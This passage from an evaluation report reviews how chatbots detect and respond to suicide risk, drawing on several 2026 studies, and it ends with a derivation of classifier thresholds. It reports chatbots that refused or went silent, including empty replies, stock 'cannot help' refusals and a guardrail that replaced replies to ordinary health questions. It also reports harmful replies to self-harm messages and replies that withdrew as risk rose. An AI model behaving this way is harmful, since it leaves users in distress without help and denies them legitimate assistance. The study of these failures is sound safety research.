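A conflict of interest does not make a result wrong. The Ash study reports and describes all three failures, and the Sword researchers published the majority-vote analysis that made their system look worse. The greater risk is in choices that seem reasonable but happen to favour the product. For example, dividing three failures by 800 conversations instead of by 80 gives a rate ten times lower, although both numbers are correct.

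Outsiders can correct such choices only if they can see the data. Spring Health has published its simulated conversations, the clinicians' ratings and its code. Sword Health has published its conversations but not its code. Slingshot AI's evidence is the most realistic but also the hardest to check. The company has published no transcripts because they contain private disclosures by real people.

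Independent groups can test a public chatbot without the developer's help. Axios' *Study* (2026) covers a report by one such group, Transluce, which found that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk. OpenAI welcomed the "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards work and where they need improvement. Transluce planned to release its tools as open source by the end of 2026, which would let others repeat the tests.

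A group that sends its own test messages to a chatbot can't measure how common risk is among real users or how often a hidden classifier misses it. To measure these, the chatbot's operator would have to let independent clinicians read a random sample of real conversations on its secure systems. The clinicians could choose the sample and set the definition of risk before seeing any results. They could then publish the numbers of conversations read, cases found and cases the classifier missed, without releasing any transcripts.

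## A correct flag and a safe response

Even when a classifier correctly flags "I've finished the letters and I won't be here on Monday", the chatbot may reply with only a crisis line number. Conversely, in the Ash audit, the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 risky conversations that its classifier had missed. Evaluators therefore have to test detection and response separately.

Sometimes a correct flag cannot trigger the intended measure. ChatGPT can notify a trusted contact only if the user has nominated one, and Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be difficult for someone in crisis. A safety filter can also leave a user with no answer. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models for the company Scale AI. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2%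 of those with escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that treats every refusal as safe would count these empty responses as successes.

### Grading replies with VERA-MH

VERA-MH uses a language model to grade how chatbots respond to simulated users at risk of suicide. Bentley and colleagues examined whether its grades match those of clinicians. They generated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as the chatbot. Three clinicians rated every conversation on a five-part rubric.

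| Part of the rubric | Example of a response with high potential for harm |
|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | The chatbot does not react to signs of suicide risk |
| Confirms risk | It does not ask about suicidal thoughts or safety when it should |
| Guides to human care | It gives no crisis resources when the user needs them |
| Supportive conversation | It blames or shames the user |
| Follows AI boundaries | It encourages the user to rely on AI instead of people |

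The clinicians could also rate each part as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, or not relevant. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. GPT-4o, the judge, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, but a consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings. When the researchers treated the judge as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

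The study is good evidence that the judge applies this rubric much as these clinicians do. Every user was simulated, so the study does not show that responses that score well on the rubric help people. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric, so outside clinicians might agree with them less. The conversations also came from only ten user profiles, all adults.

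The judge is less dependable for the worst responses. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as the judge matched between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "high potential for harm". A single criterion can move a rating from best to worst. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common pair of ratings was "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

The grades show that detection and response can differ widely. GPT-4o rated the chatbot as failing to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in half of the 90 conversations, but as failing to give a specific 24-hour crisis resource in only 12%. Newer models have replaced these chatbots, but a test that checked only for a crisis line number would have missed their most common failure.

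### The same conversation with and without a protocol

The Sword Health researchers tested how much a chatbot's response improves when a flag comes with instructions. When their system confirms a risk, it gives the chatbot a protocol for its next reply. The chatbot should acknowledge what the user disclosed, offer support and recommend suitable help. If the signs are ambiguous, it should ask for clarification first.

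*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* ran each simulated conversation until the system first confirmed a risk, then continued it in two versions, with and without the protocol. Psychologists who did not know that the study compared two versions judged whether the chatbot's response was proportionate to the risk. The table gives the estimated probability of each judgement, after allowing for differences between psychologists.

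| Response to the risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with protocol | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with protocol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| No meaningful response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The protocol clearly helped both chatbots, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 7 to 50 percentage points for GPT-5-chat and from 39 to 74 for Qwen3.5-27B. The psychologists agreed only moderately with each other on these judgements, and some may have recognised the protocol's style.

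Qwen3.5-27B did far worse than GPT-5-chat without the flag but almost as well with it. The same flag therefore helped the weaker chatbot more than twice as much. An operator cannot work out the harm of a missed flag without knowing how its chatbot responds unaided.

The last row measures over-escalation, a response stronger than the situation warrants, such as urging a user to call emergency services when a question would have been enough. Over-escalation rose only slightly, but the measure excludes replies to false alarms in safe conversations, where over-escalation is most likely. Rating the replies in the roughly 20 safe conversations that the system wrongly flagged would have taken little extra work and given a first indication of how false alarms affect conversations.

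### Recognised crises and incomplete help

In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (TIME, October 2026), Nix reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. *DistressBench*, from the same month, measures this gap. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations, most with three user messages and the rest with one. For each conversation, a clinician settled on 6 to 20 weighted criteria for a good reply, and a panel of three language models judged whether the chatbot's final reply met them.

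The median model met 98.2% of the weighted criteria for not moralising, 82.5% for recognising the crisis, 70.3% for practical resources and only 46.0% for calming the situation. The 25 models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in a total of 36,337 scored conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the model missed at least one criterion for resources. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

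Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations behind the 35.3% figure and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, while 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The share of recognised crises that ended without any route to help is therefore much smaller, at about 2% (0.353 × 0.055). Most of the other failed responses contained advice that was incomplete or too general. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had mentioned a route earlier and did not repeat it in its final reply. The scoring rule counts this as a failure, but a user who received a crisis line's number two messages earlier may not need it again.

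This study also judges recognition by what is visible in the reply. The clinicians disagreed about whether a chatbot must name the user's distress or can show understanding in other ways. A low recognition score is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to detect the crisis.

Rein and colleagues studied why models left things out by showing each of 22 models its own reply beside one that met a criterion the model had failed. For criteria that carried 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the better reply after reading the criterion, but did not prefer that reply without it. The model could not tell the replies apart for criteria that carried only 4% of the lost weight. In 39% of their explanations about resources, the models justified leaving the resource out. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a different standard for what a reply should contain, which better detection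 would not change. However, a preference between two finished replies may not explain how a model came to write one of them.

*DistressBench* is poorly suited to measuring over-escalation. Every conversation concerns suicide, self-harm or acute distress, so a chatbot that gave crisis numbers to everyone would lose few points. Longer replies also tend to score higher. The leading model's median reply had 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and a simple adjustment for length would move it from first place to seventh. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for presenting resources in an overwhelming way, which is sensible when the user is in crisis.

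### Harmful, formulaic and withdrawn replies

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, JMIR Mental Health, 2026) tested five models on 2,044 single messages, about 40% of which a language model had labelled as crises. Each model answered every message three times, and a language model graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Average grade | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
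|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| grok-4-fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| llama-4-scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

Grok-4-fast has a higher average grade than gpt-4o-mini but gave harmful replies about six times as often, so the average is misleading here. Gpt-4o-mini's average is low because it often gave people in crisis a stock apology, said it could not help and suggested they see a professional. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that such replies may discourage people from seeking help again. Gpt-4o-mini was also the judge, but it did not obviously favour itself, since it gave its own replies the lowest average.

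The study also shows that a model can identify a risk when classifying a message but not treat it as one when replying. Given a list of categories, gpt-4o-mini labelled a question about injuring oneself as self-harm, but it answered the same question like a general medical query when it was sent as an ordinary chat message. A guardrail classifier could help in such a case by giving the chatbot the message's category.

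A chatbot may also become more distant as the signs of danger increase. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients who disclosed one more risk factor in each of seven messages. The therapists then marked the contents of 829 replies by the open model OLMo-2-32b. As the risk factors accumulated, the model acknowledged the risk more often but invited the user to keep talking less often. Only 14% of all replies contained such an invitation. A test that measured only whether the model recognized risk would have shown it improving over the conversation.

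Judd and colleagues argue that users may feel stigmatised if a chatbot withdraws after they confide in it. They tested only one model and no real clients, but in Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, only two of six models consistently encouraged users to keep talking. Sentio leaves open whether models should do this. Further conversation could support the user until a person can help, but a system that cannot ensure anyone's safety might do better to stop and insist on human help.

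### Missed danger and needless interruption

The quality of the response affects the choice of threshold, because a false positive does more harm if it triggers a cold or alarming reply.

The case for favouring sensitivity is that missing a crisis is dangerous and the chatbot can often repair a false alarm in its next message. If it asks about suicide unnecessarily, the user can say no. Judd and colleagues cite research in clinical settings which found that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

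*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that checks chatbots' replies against rules set by two trainees in clinical psychology. When it is unclear whether a sign of danger is present, the guardrail treats it as present. On 500 health questions designed to test for excessive caution, the guardrail replaced 16% of the replies with a fallback message, up from 6% before the rules and prompts were revised. It added a referral to another 73% and left 11% unchanged. After seeing the drawbacks of this default, both trainees chose to keep it. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether this default catches crises that a less cautious one would miss, and they do not consider the guardrail ready for use.

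The main argument against favouring sensitivity is that false alarms may cause missed crises. Someone who receives a hotline number after every sad remark may stop making such remarks, and the classifier then has nothing to detect.

According to NPR, Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. An alert to another person might have brought her help, but if she had expected one, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

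### From a cost ratio to a threshold

An operator can make this trade-off explicit by stating how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Suppose a classifier estimates that a message calls for a response with probability p. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the expected cost of staying silent is p × M, and the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p) × F. A flag is the better choice when:

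p > F ÷ (F + M) = 1 ÷ (1 + R)

R is the ratio M ÷ F. The ratios in the next table are invented, but they show why one classifier may need several thresholds.

| What the flag triggers | Cost ratio | Flag if the probability is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| The chatbot asks a gentle question | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The chatbot displays a crisis line number | 100 | 1% |
| A human reviewer reads the conversation | 20 | 5% |
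| A relative receives a notice | 4 | 20% |

Published metrics also contain such ratios. ERDE, an early-detection score, counts a missed person as nearly eight false alarms, which implies a threshold of about 11%.

The ratio should also reflect what the chatbot does without a flag. In the Sword experiment, the protocol raised the chance of a proper response by 59.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 25.6 for GPT-5-chat, so a miss loses only 43% as much benefit with GPT-5-chat. If a ratio of 100 is right for Qwen3.5-27B, the ratio for GPT-5-chat is about 43, and the threshold rises from 1% to 2.3%. This assumes that false alarms are equally harmful with both chatbots, which the experiment did not test.

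The formula works only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for the operator's own users. If half of the messages in the classifier's training data were risky, a score of 0.5 may correspond to a 1% probability of risk in a service where 1% of messages are risky. The operator has to correct the scores for its own base rate before applying the threshold.

An operator can also choose between two versions of a classifier by deciding how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. On messages that the two trainees had labelled, Lyu and colleagues' revision lowered the sensitivity of the guardrail's crisis signal from 94.4% to 83.3% and raised its specificity from 27.6% to 60.5%. If 1% of 10,000 messages were crises, the older version would find about 11 more of them than the revision and raise about 3,260 more false alarms. The older version is therefore better only if a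 miss is at least 293 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than 47 times as bad, raising no flags would be better than using either version. These figures are rough, because the two sensitivities appear to differ by only two messages out of 18.

On the same numbers, the older version would catch fewer crises overall if more than one in 293 of its extra false alarms led someone to hide a later crisis that the classifier would otherwise have caught. None of these studies measured how often false alarms discourage disclosure. An operator could measure this by randomly varying the threshold for the mildest response, such as a gentle question, and comparing how often users in each group later disclose distress.
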